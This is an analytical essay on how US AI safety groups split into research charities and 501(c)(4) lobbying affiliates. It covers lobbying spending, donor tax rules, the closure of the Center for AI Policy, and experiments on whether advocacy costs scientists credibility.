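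IFP Action spent about $612,000 in its first two years, 2022 and 2023. Of that, $505,000 went to two grants, including $120,000 to the Humanity Forward Foundation. In 2024 it made no grants and spent $180,929 in total, so it cannot have spent more than that on lobbying that year.

The lobbying limit does not explain why IFP needs this affiliate. The charity spent about $3.6 million in 2023, according to Siviq. A charity that size with the 501(h) election can spend roughly $330,000 a year on lobbying, well above IFP Action's entire budget of $212,136. IFP may have wanted room to expand its lobbying, or a way to accept money that donors could give only to a 501(c)(4).

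Outsiders also can't rely on labels to tell these two organizations apart. IFP, the charity, describes itself on its tax return as a "research and advocacy organization", and Ridge Path Strategies described IFP Action to Congress as a "Thinktank/Policy Advocacy Organization".

### Which affiliate spends the most on lobbying?

The EA Forum post compares the more than $100 million that the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by "the biggest AI safety c4", meaning the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. But ARI spent several times as much as the Action Fund.

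Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) spent $2.81 million on federal lobbying between April 2024 and early 2026, according to Legis1, a service that tracks Congress. ARI itself reported spending $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). If it spent similar amounts in the second and fourth quarters, its 2024 total was about $700,000, which leaves about $2.1 million for 2025.

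ARI's $2.81 million total should already include its payments to outside lobbying firms, because an organization that files its own reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act has to count them. The firms report the same money as income, so adding their figures to ARI's total would count it twice. Legis1 lists $980,000 in fees from ARI to three firms: $600,000 to Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global.

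The fees do not exactly match ARI's tax return, which shows $240,000 paid to Navigators Global in 2024 alone and $227,500 to Kountoupes. Some of Navigators' work may have fallen outside the Act's definition of lobbying, or one of the figures may be wrong. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with the Action Fund.

Sources also disagree about the Action Fund. Longterm Wiki gives $420,000 for 2025, not $310,000, and $490,000 for 2024. Even the higher 2025 figure is only a fifth of ARI's. The post's claim could hold if ARI were not counted as an AI safety group, but there are two reasons to count it. ARI lists the misuse and misalignment of powerful AI systems as one of its three areas of work, and the post discusses ARI as an example of a safety funder's support for lobbying. ARI also works on scams, children's use of chatbots and competition with China, which is the case for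 excluding it.

ARI's spending is large even by the standards of AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that Anthropic spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and OpenAI nearly $3 million. ARI spent roughly two-thirds as much as either. The industry as a whole still spends far more. The EA Forum post quotes an estimate that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related work in the first nine months of 2025, though that would include clients for whom AI was one issue among many.

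These totals help show which groups legally need a 501(c)(4). A charity with the 501(h) election must spend about $5.4 million a year on its mission to be allowed $420,000 of lobbying, and many research institutes are that large. No charity can spend $2.1 million on lobbying under the election, whatever its budget. The comparison is rough because the Act and the tax rules define lobbying differently, but ARI probably still could not do all its lobbying as a charity.

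The Act also leaves out much of what a lobbying group does. ARI's tax return reports $1.36 million for its advocacy and lobbying program in 2024, nearly twice the estimate of $700,000 for its lobbying under the Act. Groups also spend money on building relationships with congressional offices and arguing for broad principles, and much of that work is not lobbying under either law.

### Groups with a single legal body

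ControlAI has briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany, according to the EA Forum post. A group like this has little need for a separate research charity if it mainly wants to persuade people of a conclusion it has already reached. It can also be open about that purpose, so that lawmakers don't mistake its briefings for neutral reviews.

The post argues more broadly for putting lobbying first because AI companies can ignore safety research that would slow them down, so new safety methods will remain optional until a law requires them. Legislation could also delay development and give researchers more time. This is a good reason for some lobbying, but it does not show that lobbyists can do without researchers. A law that requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities is of little value if nobody knows how to design the tests.

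The AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project may also belong in this category. Both focus on policy, but that does not establish their tax status or rule out a related charity. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* recounts the closure of the Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group.

Other institutions keep to research. RAND is a charity, as is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of a university, so it has no tax status of its own. If Georgetown lobbied Congress about student loans, that would count toward the same legal limit as any lobbying by CSET. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is in a similar position because it operates under another charity's legal status.

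These institutions have practical reasons to be careful about lobbying, though their charity status does not show that they never do it. RAND does much of its research for government agencies, which would be uncomfortable with a contractor that campaigned against their policies. METR needs access to AI companies' unreleased models, and companies might be slower to grant it to a group that was lobbying for stricter regulation of them.

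Several charities advocate openly without a lobbying affiliate. A commenter on the EA Forum post named MIRI, PauseAI US and Palisade Research as examples, and argued that the difference between research and advocacy matters more than that between a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4). The post's author agreed but defended the tax categories as useful shorthand for donors. Legis1 lists Palisade, along with Anthropic and the AI company Cohere, among the organizations actively lobbying on AI governance.

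For a charity seeking a pause in AI development, the rule against campaigning for a goal that only legislation can achieve may matter more than the spending limit. PauseAI US wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and MIRI has argued for an international halt. If an examiner objected that only a law could achieve a halt, such a group could answer that AI companies might agree to stop voluntarily, or that a president might act under existing law. It could also point to its public education work.

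Unlike the paired organizations, these charities can't move their most controversial statements to an affiliate with a different name. Anyone who dislikes MIRI's statements will therefore associate them with its research. But nobody can accuse MIRI of hiding its advocacy behind a neutral-looking sister organization.

### Election money and Public First Action

Carson also co-founded Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The 501(c)(4) backs candidates who favor AI regulation. By June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. It has ties to three PACs. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First supports candidates from both parties.

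Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, about a quarter of the total and nearly four times ARI's 2024 revenue. The gift doesn't break ARI's rule against taking corporate money, because the two organizations are separate. But the rule is weaker evidence of ARI's independence from AI companies than it seems, because Carson leads ARI and also helped found Public First Action.

CRI is connected to super PACs through legally separate organizations. It names ARI as its sister organization, ARI's president is Carson, and Carson's other group sends money to super PACs. Nothing in the tax or lobbying filings suggests that CRI has paid for any campaigning, but a member of Congress whose opponent benefited from one of those PACs could trace the connection in a few minutes.

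ARI also has a more direct link to elections through its own political action committee, which filed a report with the Federal Election Commission shortly before New York's June 23 primary (ARI PAC, 2026). Gastfriend signed the report. CRI's description of the two groups lists political activities among ARI's functions.

Public First Action's main critic has been Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, which objected to the group passing at least $5.5 million in anonymous money to super PACs. Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed, and a condition on its gift meant that this money must have come from others. Six people had given openly and directly to the PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic.

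Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, citing a general policy. Transformer found this secrecy ironic because the group puts "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its list of AI policy issues. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was working to amplify the public's demand for AI safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". His argument supports spending the money, but it doesn't justify keeping the donors secret.

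Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had openly given $500,000 to one of the PACs, offered a better defense, telling Transformer that routing donations through a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". Transformer accepted that the practice is not unusual in Washington. It also acknowledged that secrecy about AI systems and secrecy about campaign donors create different dangers, so a group could consistently care more about the first. The charge of hypocrisy is therefore debatable, but the complaint that voters could not see who was paying to influence them is much harder to answer.

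On the industry side, money moves in the opposite direction, from a super PAC to a nonprofit. Leading the Future (2026) reported raising $50.3 million in 2025 and ending the year with $39.3 million. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super PAC funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that promotes the federal rules favored by much of the industry and does not disclose its donors. Transformer thinks Build American AI almost certainly has other sources of money, but considers the arrangement less troubling because the nonprofit is not the network's main tool for influencing elections. The nonprofit may still affect elections, since NOTUS reported that such groups can run ads about a candidate's record on AI without naming their donors, as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" and "defeat".

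## Do donors' tax rules explain the split better than a wish for neutrality?

Tax rules give an AI governance group a strong reason to form two entities, whether or not it cares about looking neutral. A charity can take money from foundations, donor-advised funds and people who want a deduction, while its affiliate can lobby without limit. Tax rules are a weaker explanation for lobbying groups' small share of AI safety money, because some large funders could legally give them more.

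### How the rules steer each kind of donor

Individuals who give to a lobbying affiliate lose only the deduction, but institutions face restrictions that matter more.

A private foundation owes tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying. But it may give a public charity general support, and the charity may spend some of that money on lobbying within its own limit. Suppose a foundation gives $1 million in general support to an AI research charity that spends $3 million a year and has made the 501(h) election. The charity could spend $300,000 on lobbying that year, and the foundation would owe no tax on the grant. A foundation may also fund a project that includes some lobbying, as long as its grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a $500,000 project on AI testing included $50,000 for lobbying, the foundation could give up to $450,000.

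Grants to a 501(c)(4) take more work. The foundation must vet the recipient first, sign an agreement on how the recipient will use the money, collect reports on the spending and report the grant to the IRS. The agreement must also rule out lobbying. So a foundation that doesn't mind supporting a little lobbying can do so more easily through the research charity than through the lobbying affiliate.

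A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor, which legally owns the money. The donor takes the tax deduction when contributing and recommends grants later. A sponsor that wants to fund a 501(c)(4) has to supervise the grant much as a foundation would, and most sponsors avoid such grants. An AI engineer who puts shares into one of these accounts in a high-income year may therefore rule out most gifts to lobbying groups before choosing any recipient.

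| Donor | Gift to a research charity | Gift to a lobbying affiliate |
|---|---|---|
| **Individual** | Deductible, within limits | Not deductible |
| **Private foundation** | Can give general support | Can fund charitable work other than lobbying, under supervision |
| **Donor-advised fund** | Routine | Most sponsors avoid it |
| **Employer matching program** | Usually eligible | Often ineligible |

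A former researcher at the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that ran out of money in 2025, estimated that foundations, donor-advised funds and matching programs supply about 38 percent of US giving, and that 501(c)(4)s often can't get any of it. The estimate is rough and overstates the barrier, since a foundation can pay for a 501(c)(4)'s research. Still, a lobbying group would have good reason to form a charity if that gave it access to even part of this money.

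### What a $1 million gift costs the donor

The EA Forum post that argues for putting lobbying first recommends that donors compare gifts by their after-tax cost. In its example, someone with $5 million of income gives $1 million in cash to a charity in 2026. The post puts the after-tax cost of that gift at $658,750, so giving $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost the donor no more.

The calculation depends on two changes in the tax law that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The first is that individuals can now deduct only the part of their charitable gifts for the year that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025). For this donor, that floor is $25,000, which leaves $975,000 to deduct.

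The second change in effect caps the value of deductions at 35 percent for people in the top tax bracket, who pay 37 percent on their highest income. The U.S. Code's *Overall limitation on itemized deductions* reduces their itemized deductions by 2/37 of either the deductions or their income above the point where the top bracket begins, whichever is less. This donor's income is far above that point, so the $975,000 deduction shrinks by about $52,700, to about $922,300. At 37 percent, that saves $341,250, which is 35 percent of $975,000. Zaretsky's *Deductions, Deficits, And Tax Credits* cites a congressional analysis that also found that top earners now get the same 35 percent benefit as people in the next bracket down.

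The post's figure is therefore right for a donor who already itemizes. Cilluffo, Buffie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* that only people whose itemized expenses exceed the standard deduction benefit from itemizing. A donor with no other expenses to itemize would give up the standard deduction to claim the gift, so the gift would cost somewhat more. State taxes can lower the cost, because some states also allow a deduction.

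Gifts of stock change the result considerably, as the post notes. Taft's *Charitable Giving After the OBBBA* explains that the new law keeps the basic structure of the charitable deduction, and a donor of shares held for more than a year can still generally deduct their full market value without paying tax on the gain. Suppose the donor's $1 million gift consists of shares that cost $100,000. Selling them would have incurred about $214,200 in federal tax on the $900,000 gain, at a combined rate of 23.8 percent. The shares were therefore worth only $785,800 to the donor, who recovers $341,250 of that through the deduction.

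| $1 million gift to a charity | Saved by the deduction | Capital gains tax avoided | Cost to the donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, under the 2025 rules | $370,000 | None | $630,000 |
| Cash, under the 2026 rules | $341,250 | None | $658,750 |
| Shares bought for $100,000, under the 2026 rules | $341,250 | $214,200 | $444,550 |

The donor could also give shares directly to a 501(c)(4) and avoid the tax on the gain, but would get no deduction. For the same $444,550, the lobbying group would receive shares worth about $566,000. This matters in AI safety because many potential donors work for AI companies and hold shares that have risen steeply.

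A donor of cash should therefore prefer the lobbying group if a dollar of lobbying does at least 1.52 times as much good as a dollar of research. For the donor of shares, the figure is about 1.77. Someone who thinks research groups already have plenty of money could easily believe that lobbying does that much more good, so the deduction gives wealthy individuals a real but moderate incentive to choose research groups.

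The incentive can disappear for smaller gifts. The post describes an Anthropic engineer with $3 million of income who gets no deduction for giving $15,000, because that is exactly the floor. But the floor applies to the year's total giving. If the engineer had already given $15,000 to a food bank, a further gift to an AI research charity would be fully deductible, subject to the 35 percent limit. People who don't itemize now also have a small incentive to choose charities. Taft reports that some can deduct up to $1,000 of gifts, or $2,000 for married couples filing jointly.

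### Where the large grants go

The post's main evidence of a funding gap comes from grants by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which it calls the biggest funder in the field. In 2025 the funder gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, and nearly $40 million to MATS, a research fellowship. All three are charities. The post's author found only one notable grant to a 501(c)(4), $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in August 2024.

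The ARI grant was probably separate from the $3 million for ARI's sister charity, because the former Center for AI Policy researcher wrote that Open Philanthropy had made large grants for both ARI's 501(c)(4) and 501(c)(3) work.

The post also reported that only three of the funder's 158 listed AI grants in 2025 were for policy work. A commenter replied that this was too low and named several other grants of more than $1 million, including ones to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. The author conceded that searching the list for the word "policy" was unreliable, but believed that all the additional recipients were charities. The correction weakens the claim that the funder neglects policy, but not the claim that it rarely funds 501(c)(4)s.

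Other funders treat 501(c)(4)s differently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported several, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Founders Pledge excludes them from its AI recommendations, and the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't seem to have funded any. The former researcher estimated from public grant lists that less than 2 percent of AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, and gave a range of 1 to 15 percent to allow for unreported gifts. Someone familiar with the field suggested 2.5 percent, or about $20 million a year if total spending is about $800 million. These are informed guesses, and funders have reasons to keep political grants off public lists.

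Tax rules can't fully explain this pattern. Open Philanthropy had a legal way to fund lobbying and used it for immigration reform, through a grant to IFP Action. The post attributes Coefficient Giving's caution about AI lobbying to its reputation. It also cites a January 2025 observation that the funder had recently stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks. Most think tanks are charities, so their tax status would not explain that decision.

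The funding of charities that advocate openly is a partial test of the tax explanation. If donors avoided lobbying groups mainly because of the tax rules, charities such as PauseAI US and Palisade Research should be well funded, because they can accept deductible gifts and foundation grants. But the commenter who cited them said that every group on their list, except perhaps MIRI, was short of money. The commenter accepted that 501(c)(4)s are at a disadvantage, but doubted that this did much to cause the shortage. The post's author thought it mattered more. Neither had systematic data, but the commenter's examples suggest that many funders dislike advocacy itself, whatever the group's tax status.

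### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for binding safety laws. Four volunteers launched it in June 2023, and by January 2025 it had ten staff. It drafted a bill that would have required private audits of the most advanced AI models and let a new government office block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. In less than two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and published 14 research papers. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed.

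In May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published an appeal for money. The group needed about $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. In 2024 donors had written six-figure checks after half-hour calls, but the group's funding had since fallen by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were among the funders that had turned it down.

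The appeal failed, and the Center for AI Policy announced on its website that it had ceased most operations as of June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It kept a network of young advocates and a service that reviews draft legislation in confidence. To restart, it would have needed about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

Tax rules contributed to the group's difficulties. According to Green-Lowe, one private donor had pledged money for a partner 501(c)(3) that the group was setting up, but IRS delays were holding up the gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, an earlier supporter, had announced that it would limit its grants to 501(c)(4)s. The partner charity is unusually direct evidence for the tax explanation, because a group that openly lobbied was creating a second entity to receive a particular donor's money. Nothing in the appeal suggests that the group wanted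 the charity to look neutral.

### Green-Lowe's case for advocacy

Green-Lowe argued that the group's closure was part of a wider mistake. From staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He left out his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1. He did not publish the list of names, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified people.

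Green-Lowe's argument assumes that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. A construction crew of a thousand can use a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two should spend its time building. In the same way, he wrote, the 200th study of AI's risks has little effect if only 60 advocates can use it. He also addressed the objection that researchers talk to policymakers too. If every researcher spent 10 percent of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as a professional, he answered, that would add the equivalent of only about 10 advocates, and the ratio of researchers to advocates would still be almost 3 to 1.

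The comparison with builders is weaker than it looks, because a surveyor's work is useful only to the crew on that site, while legislative staff, regulators and companies can all use a published study without an advocate's help. For example, the Office of Technology Assessment influenced Congress's decision on synthetic fuels without recommending anything. Green-Lowe is more convincing when he says that posting a paper online seldom reaches the people who write laws. His argument supports spending more on getting research to policymakers, but a charity could do some of that work as education, without counting it as lobbying.

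Funders also have reasons to treat advocacy as riskier than research. A poor study usually just wastes money, whereas poor lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, and Congress seldom repeals laws outright. Some funders worried that a weak group would use up the limited time congressional staff have for the subject. The group's defenders answered that it had courted both parties, that AI would become a political issue anyway, and that a law can include an expiry date. Courting both parties and including an expiry date are reasonable precautions, but they don't show that the group was careful enough to be trusted with the risk.

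The former researcher wanted more money for advocacy but came to think that the group's own mistakes had mattered more than they first appeared. People familiar with the group's funding said it had hired too quickly, which left some staff in unsuitable roles and the team short of technical expertise. Disagreements about direction contributed to two founding members leaving. One departing member had become more pessimistic about passing significant legislation and was not excited about the team.

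Green-Lowe instead believed that funders had relied too heavily on one founder's loss of interest, which he attributed mostly to private reasons. Donors eventually told him that other groups were more cost-effective, but not how they had measured this. He wrote that he would probably have accepted their judgment if they had named people he had offended or explained why his proposals were unrealistic. Some donors may also have feared the press attacks on funders of AI policy work.

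The closure is weak evidence that tax status alone can deprive a lobbying group of the money it needs, because ARI, also a 501(c)(4), was raising and spending millions of dollars in the same period.

### What can an observer infer from two entities?

If a group would form two entities for tax reasons alone, the fact that it has two tells an observer little about its neutrality. Suppose a Senate aide thinks a group is equally likely to care or not care about keeping its research neutral. Suppose also that 90 percent of groups that care would form two entities, and 80 percent of those that don't would do so for tax reasons. Learning that the group has two entities should raise the aide's estimate that it cares from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. These percentages are invented, but the result will be similar whenever both kinds of group have nearly the same incentive to form two entities.

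The aide would learn more from choices that the tax rules don't reward, such as giving the affiliate an unrelated name and separate leaders. If 40 percent of the groups that care about neutrality would do this, but only 10 percent of other groups would, seeing it should raise the aide's estimate that a group cares about neutrality from 50 to 80 percent. The AI pairs offer little evidence of this kind. The Center for AI Safety named its affiliate after itself, and the same two people have led both the Institute for Progress (IFP) and IFP Action.

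The order in which groups form their entities also suggests a tax motive. ARI seems to have started as a lobbying group and added a charity later, and the Center for AI Policy was trying to do the same. Adding a charity lets a lobbying group receive tax-deductible donations, but it doesn't move lobbying out of an established research institute. ARI says that having two organizations also helps it reach different audiences, so money may not have been its only motive.

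The tax explanation fits IFP least well, because the charity could already accept deductible gifts and could probably have done IFP Action's lobbying within its own lobbying limit. A wish to distance the think tank from lobbying is a more plausible explanation, although the fact that the two organizations share leaders counts against it.

A structure that a group adopts for tax reasons can still protect its researchers. A charity's analysts can refuse to write a one-sided handout for the affiliate's campaign, without accusing anyone of bias, by pointing out that the work might use up the charity's lobbying allowance. A foundation's grant agreement may also commit the charity to a particular study, which makes it harder for the directors to move the study's researchers onto a campaign when a bill suddenly advances in Congress.

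Separate funding can also keep research going when lobbying loses its donors. The Center for AI Policy had its policy analysts and lobbyists in one organization, so it had to lay off most of both when the money ran out. A sister charity with its own grants might have kept the analysts employed. But their research would not necessarily have been independent, because if the same directors ran both organizations, they could still choose which questions the analysts studied and withhold findings that hurt the lobbying campaign.

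## What do experiments and older think tanks show about advocacy and credibility?

The claim that a lobbying affiliate protects a charity's reputation assumes that advocacy reduces trust in researchers and that moving the advocacy into an affiliate prevents that loss. Experiments support the first assumption strongly for partisan endorsements and weakly for ordinary policy recommendations. Nobody appears to have tested the second in an experiment on a 501(c)(3) and its 501(c)(4). The closest real case is the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and it counts against the second assumption. In 2013 a group of House conservatives barred the foundation's staff from its meetings because of what the foundation's affiliate had done.

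### Recommending a policy

Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* describes an experiment, published in 2017, in which John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University invented a climate scientist called Dave Wilson. They recruited 1,235 Americans online and showed them Wilson's biography and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview. In some versions of the post, Wilson only described new evidence about climate change. In others he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what kind, or argued for cutting carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants. Participants found him about equally credible in all of these versions, and less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

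One of Kotcher's co-authors described the experiment's limits in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation. Participants saw one mild post but not the interview itself. Wilson was an older white man who fitted the stereotype of a scientist, so a woman or a nonwhite scientist might have had less freedom to advocate. Because participants rated every version of the post as more scientific than political, the experiment did not test what happens when a scientist takes a party's side.

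The result for nuclear power suggests that people react more to the particular policy than to the act of recommending one. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment that fits this reading. Climate scientists who suggested education campaigns in opinion articles were more credible than those who only gave information, but those who recommended regulation had no such advantage. These results give AI groups that lobby mostly for regulation little reason to expect a gain in credibility or to fear a large loss.

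### Joining a protest

Thürmer and colleagues distinguish advocacy, in which scientists use their expertise to support policies through conventional channels, from activism, which is direct public action such as demonstrating. Lobbying is usually closer to advocacy. However, the activist in the first of their two studies wrote to politicians as well as attending rallies, so that study is closer to lobbying than the other experiments are.

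In that study, 491 Americans each read two profiles of environmental scientists, one of the activist and one of a scientist who explained research to the public through lectures and the media. On a seven-point scale, they rated the activist's competence at 5.44 and the other scientist's at 5.65. They thought the activist was slightly more hypocritical but agreed about equally with both scientists' messages.

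The gap in competence was 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). A drop that size would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 44th percentile, which few people would notice.

The second study, with 636 participants, found a larger loss of credibility. Police had arrested the activist scientist for trying to block a train, while the other scientist only taught and did research. Participants' confidence in the scientist's findings averaged 6.71 out of 10 for the activist and 8.15 for the other scientist, a gap of 0.54 standard deviations. Activism also lowered trust in the scientist's expertise by 0.63. The activist's ratings were still above the middle of the scale, so participants thought less of the activist without rejecting the science.

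A larger experiment seems to contradict this. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and others mentioned no scientist. There was very strong statistical evidence that the scientist's involvement made no difference to participants' trust in environmental scientists generally.

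The evidence about the individual scientist is much weaker. People who read the article without a scientist could not rate their trust in one, so Dablander and colleagues could compare only a scientist who endorsed the protest with one who joined it, and both had taken a side. Thürmer and colleagues showed why a neutral comparison matters. They reused the description of an arrested activist from an earlier experiment that had found no loss of credibility, and their participants gave the activist similar ratings. They found a loss only because they had added a scientist who stayed out of activism.

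A research charity deciding whether to start lobbying needs a comparison between some advocacy and none. Experiments that compare louder with quieter advocacy are more relevant to a charity that already lobbies and wants to do more.

### Taking a party's side

The largest losses of trust come from election endorsements. Zhang surveyed 4,260 Americans in July and August 2021 about the scientific journal *Nature*, which had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020 (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Half of them read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

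Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, by 0.85 standard deviations for being well informed and 0.63 for being unbiased. A fall of 0.85 would take someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 20th percentile. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly or did not clearly change. The endorsement didn't noticeably improve anyone's opinion of Biden, so *Nature* seems to have gained little from it.

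The loss also affected what people chose to read. Zhang offered participants articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news sites on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. About 37 percent of Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23 percent of those who had. The choice mattered in practice because the Delta variant was spreading quickly at the time.

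Other researchers have confirmed the main result. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalyzed the data and also found a strong loss of trust in *Nature* among Trump supporters. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journals Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports three new experiments with 6,281 participants, covering the 2020 and 2024 elections. Reading that journals had backed the Democrat or opposed the Republican reduced trust in science, mainly among moderates and conservatives.

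Scientists can lose credibility by expressing political views, even without endorsing a candidate. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics whose posts, based on real tweets, revealed their political views. Participants rated moderate Democrats 7 percent less credible than neutral scientists and moderate Republicans 9 percent less. The penalty for strong views was 11 percent for Democrats and 39 percent for Republicans. A separate sample of 2,000 people produced the same main findings. In the paper's 2025 version, with 4,000 respondents, neutral scientists were again rated the most credible.

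| Study | Type of advocacy | Participants | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Recommending a climate policy | 1,235 | No clear loss, except for nuclear power |
| Thürmer and colleagues, first study | Attending rallies and writing to politicians | 491 | Competence down 0.15 standard deviations |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second study | Civil disobedience | 636 | Credibility of findings down 0.54 standard deviations |
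| Dablander and colleagues | Endorsing or joining a protest | 2,856 | No loss for environmental scientists generally |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Posting political opinions | 1,700 | Credibility down 7 to 39 percent |
| Zhang | A journal's endorsement of Biden | 4,260 | Trust in the journal down 0.63 to 0.85 standard deviations among Trump supporters |
| Syropoulos and colleagues | Journals taking sides in presidential elections | 6,281 | Trust in science down, mainly among moderates and conservatives |

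Based on this evidence, a charity that recommends a testing law for AI models puts its reputation at much less risk than one whose name voters connect with a candidate. A charity can't legally campaign in elections, but its affiliate can, so the affiliate can expose the charity to this greater risk.

### Which audiences lose trust

People rarely penalize advocacy they agree with. In the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about the same, and lost trust only in Republican-leaning ones. Republicans tended to prefer scientists who leaned moderately Republican. In the civil disobedience study, the loss was smaller among left-leaning participants and those who trusted science more. So a lobbying group that needs only one party's votes may lose little by taking sides, but a group that seeks votes from both parties has to worry about losing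 trust among people who disagree with its side.

Some audiences distrust a source before it advocates anything. Conservatives thought Dave Wilson less credible whether or not he recommended a policy, so avoiding recommendations would not have made them trust him much more.

The loss of trust also depends on what people expected. Before the experiment on *Nature*, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that the journal had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought it wasn't at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This suggests that people revised their opinion of the journal because they had learned something about it, and weren't just reacting to an irritating message. If research charities work the same way, a charity with a well-known lobbying affiliate would lose less trust from each new campaign, because readers have already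 taken the affiliate into account, but a charity whose readers learn about the affiliate from a reporter could lose much more.

Journalists, who decide which experts the public hears from, show a similar bias. Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 135 journalists from several countries. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones and were 40 percent less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were 5 and 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. This difference is probably because many of the journalists were liberal, since the conservative ones penalized Democratic scientists.

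Scientists seem to overestimate how much advocacy harms their credibility. The same researchers surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment had measured. Research directors may make the same mistake, in which case some groups could be forming affiliates partly to avoid what would have been a small loss.

None of these experiments tested congressional staff. In surveys, most staff call perceived bias an obstacle, but most also trust trade associations, which lobby openly. Staff might penalize advocacy less than the public does, because they expect groups to want something and can remember whether a group's earlier claims were accurate. But they can also have stronger reasons to resent a group, because its campaign might help defeat their employer in an election.

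Pielke, who developed the idea of the honest broker, thinks institutions should be more cautious than individuals about political advocacy. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, he defends scientists' freedom to speak politically, but argues that a journal or national academy gets its authority from serving the whole public and loses it by opposing part of that public. A think tank falls somewhere between an individual scientist and a national academy. Few people expect it to represent everybody, but its name on a report is supposed to mean that the report is more than one analyst's opinion.

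### Would an affiliate prevent the loss?

The experiments above varied what a scientist or journal did, but not which legal entity did it. A direct test of separation would show all participants the same report from a research charity. Some would learn that the charity lobbies, some that a separate affiliate with the same name does, some that an affiliate with an unrelated name does, and some would learn nothing about lobbying. If people trusted the charity more when an affiliate lobbied than when the charity itself did, the separation would have helped.

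The test would be hard to run on the people who matter most, congressional staff who work on AI. Suppose a charity would lose 0.15 standard deviations of trust by lobbying, as in the study of rallies and letters, and lobbying through an affiliate would reduce the loss to 0.06. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, and they are unlikely to recruit that many staff. A small study could at least rule out a loss as large as the one *Nature* suffered among Trump supporters, which would be detectable with fewer than 50 people in total.

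Some experiments provide indirect evidence by measuring whether distrust of one source spreads to similar ones. Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement also trusted American scientists less, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, which is 15 to 25 percent of the loss for the journal. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the evidence for this smaller drop weaker than for the main result. In the civil disobedience study, trust in the activist's research field fell by 0.25, a little under half the loss in the credibility of the activist's own findings. Dablander and colleagues found no spread.

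A separate organization might therefore escape most of the distrust that another one earns. But the groups in these studies were only very loosely connected. Few American scientists had any say in what *Nature* published, whereas a charity and its affiliate may share a name, an office and a president. Distrust probably spreads more between a charity and its affiliate, but nobody has measured how much more.

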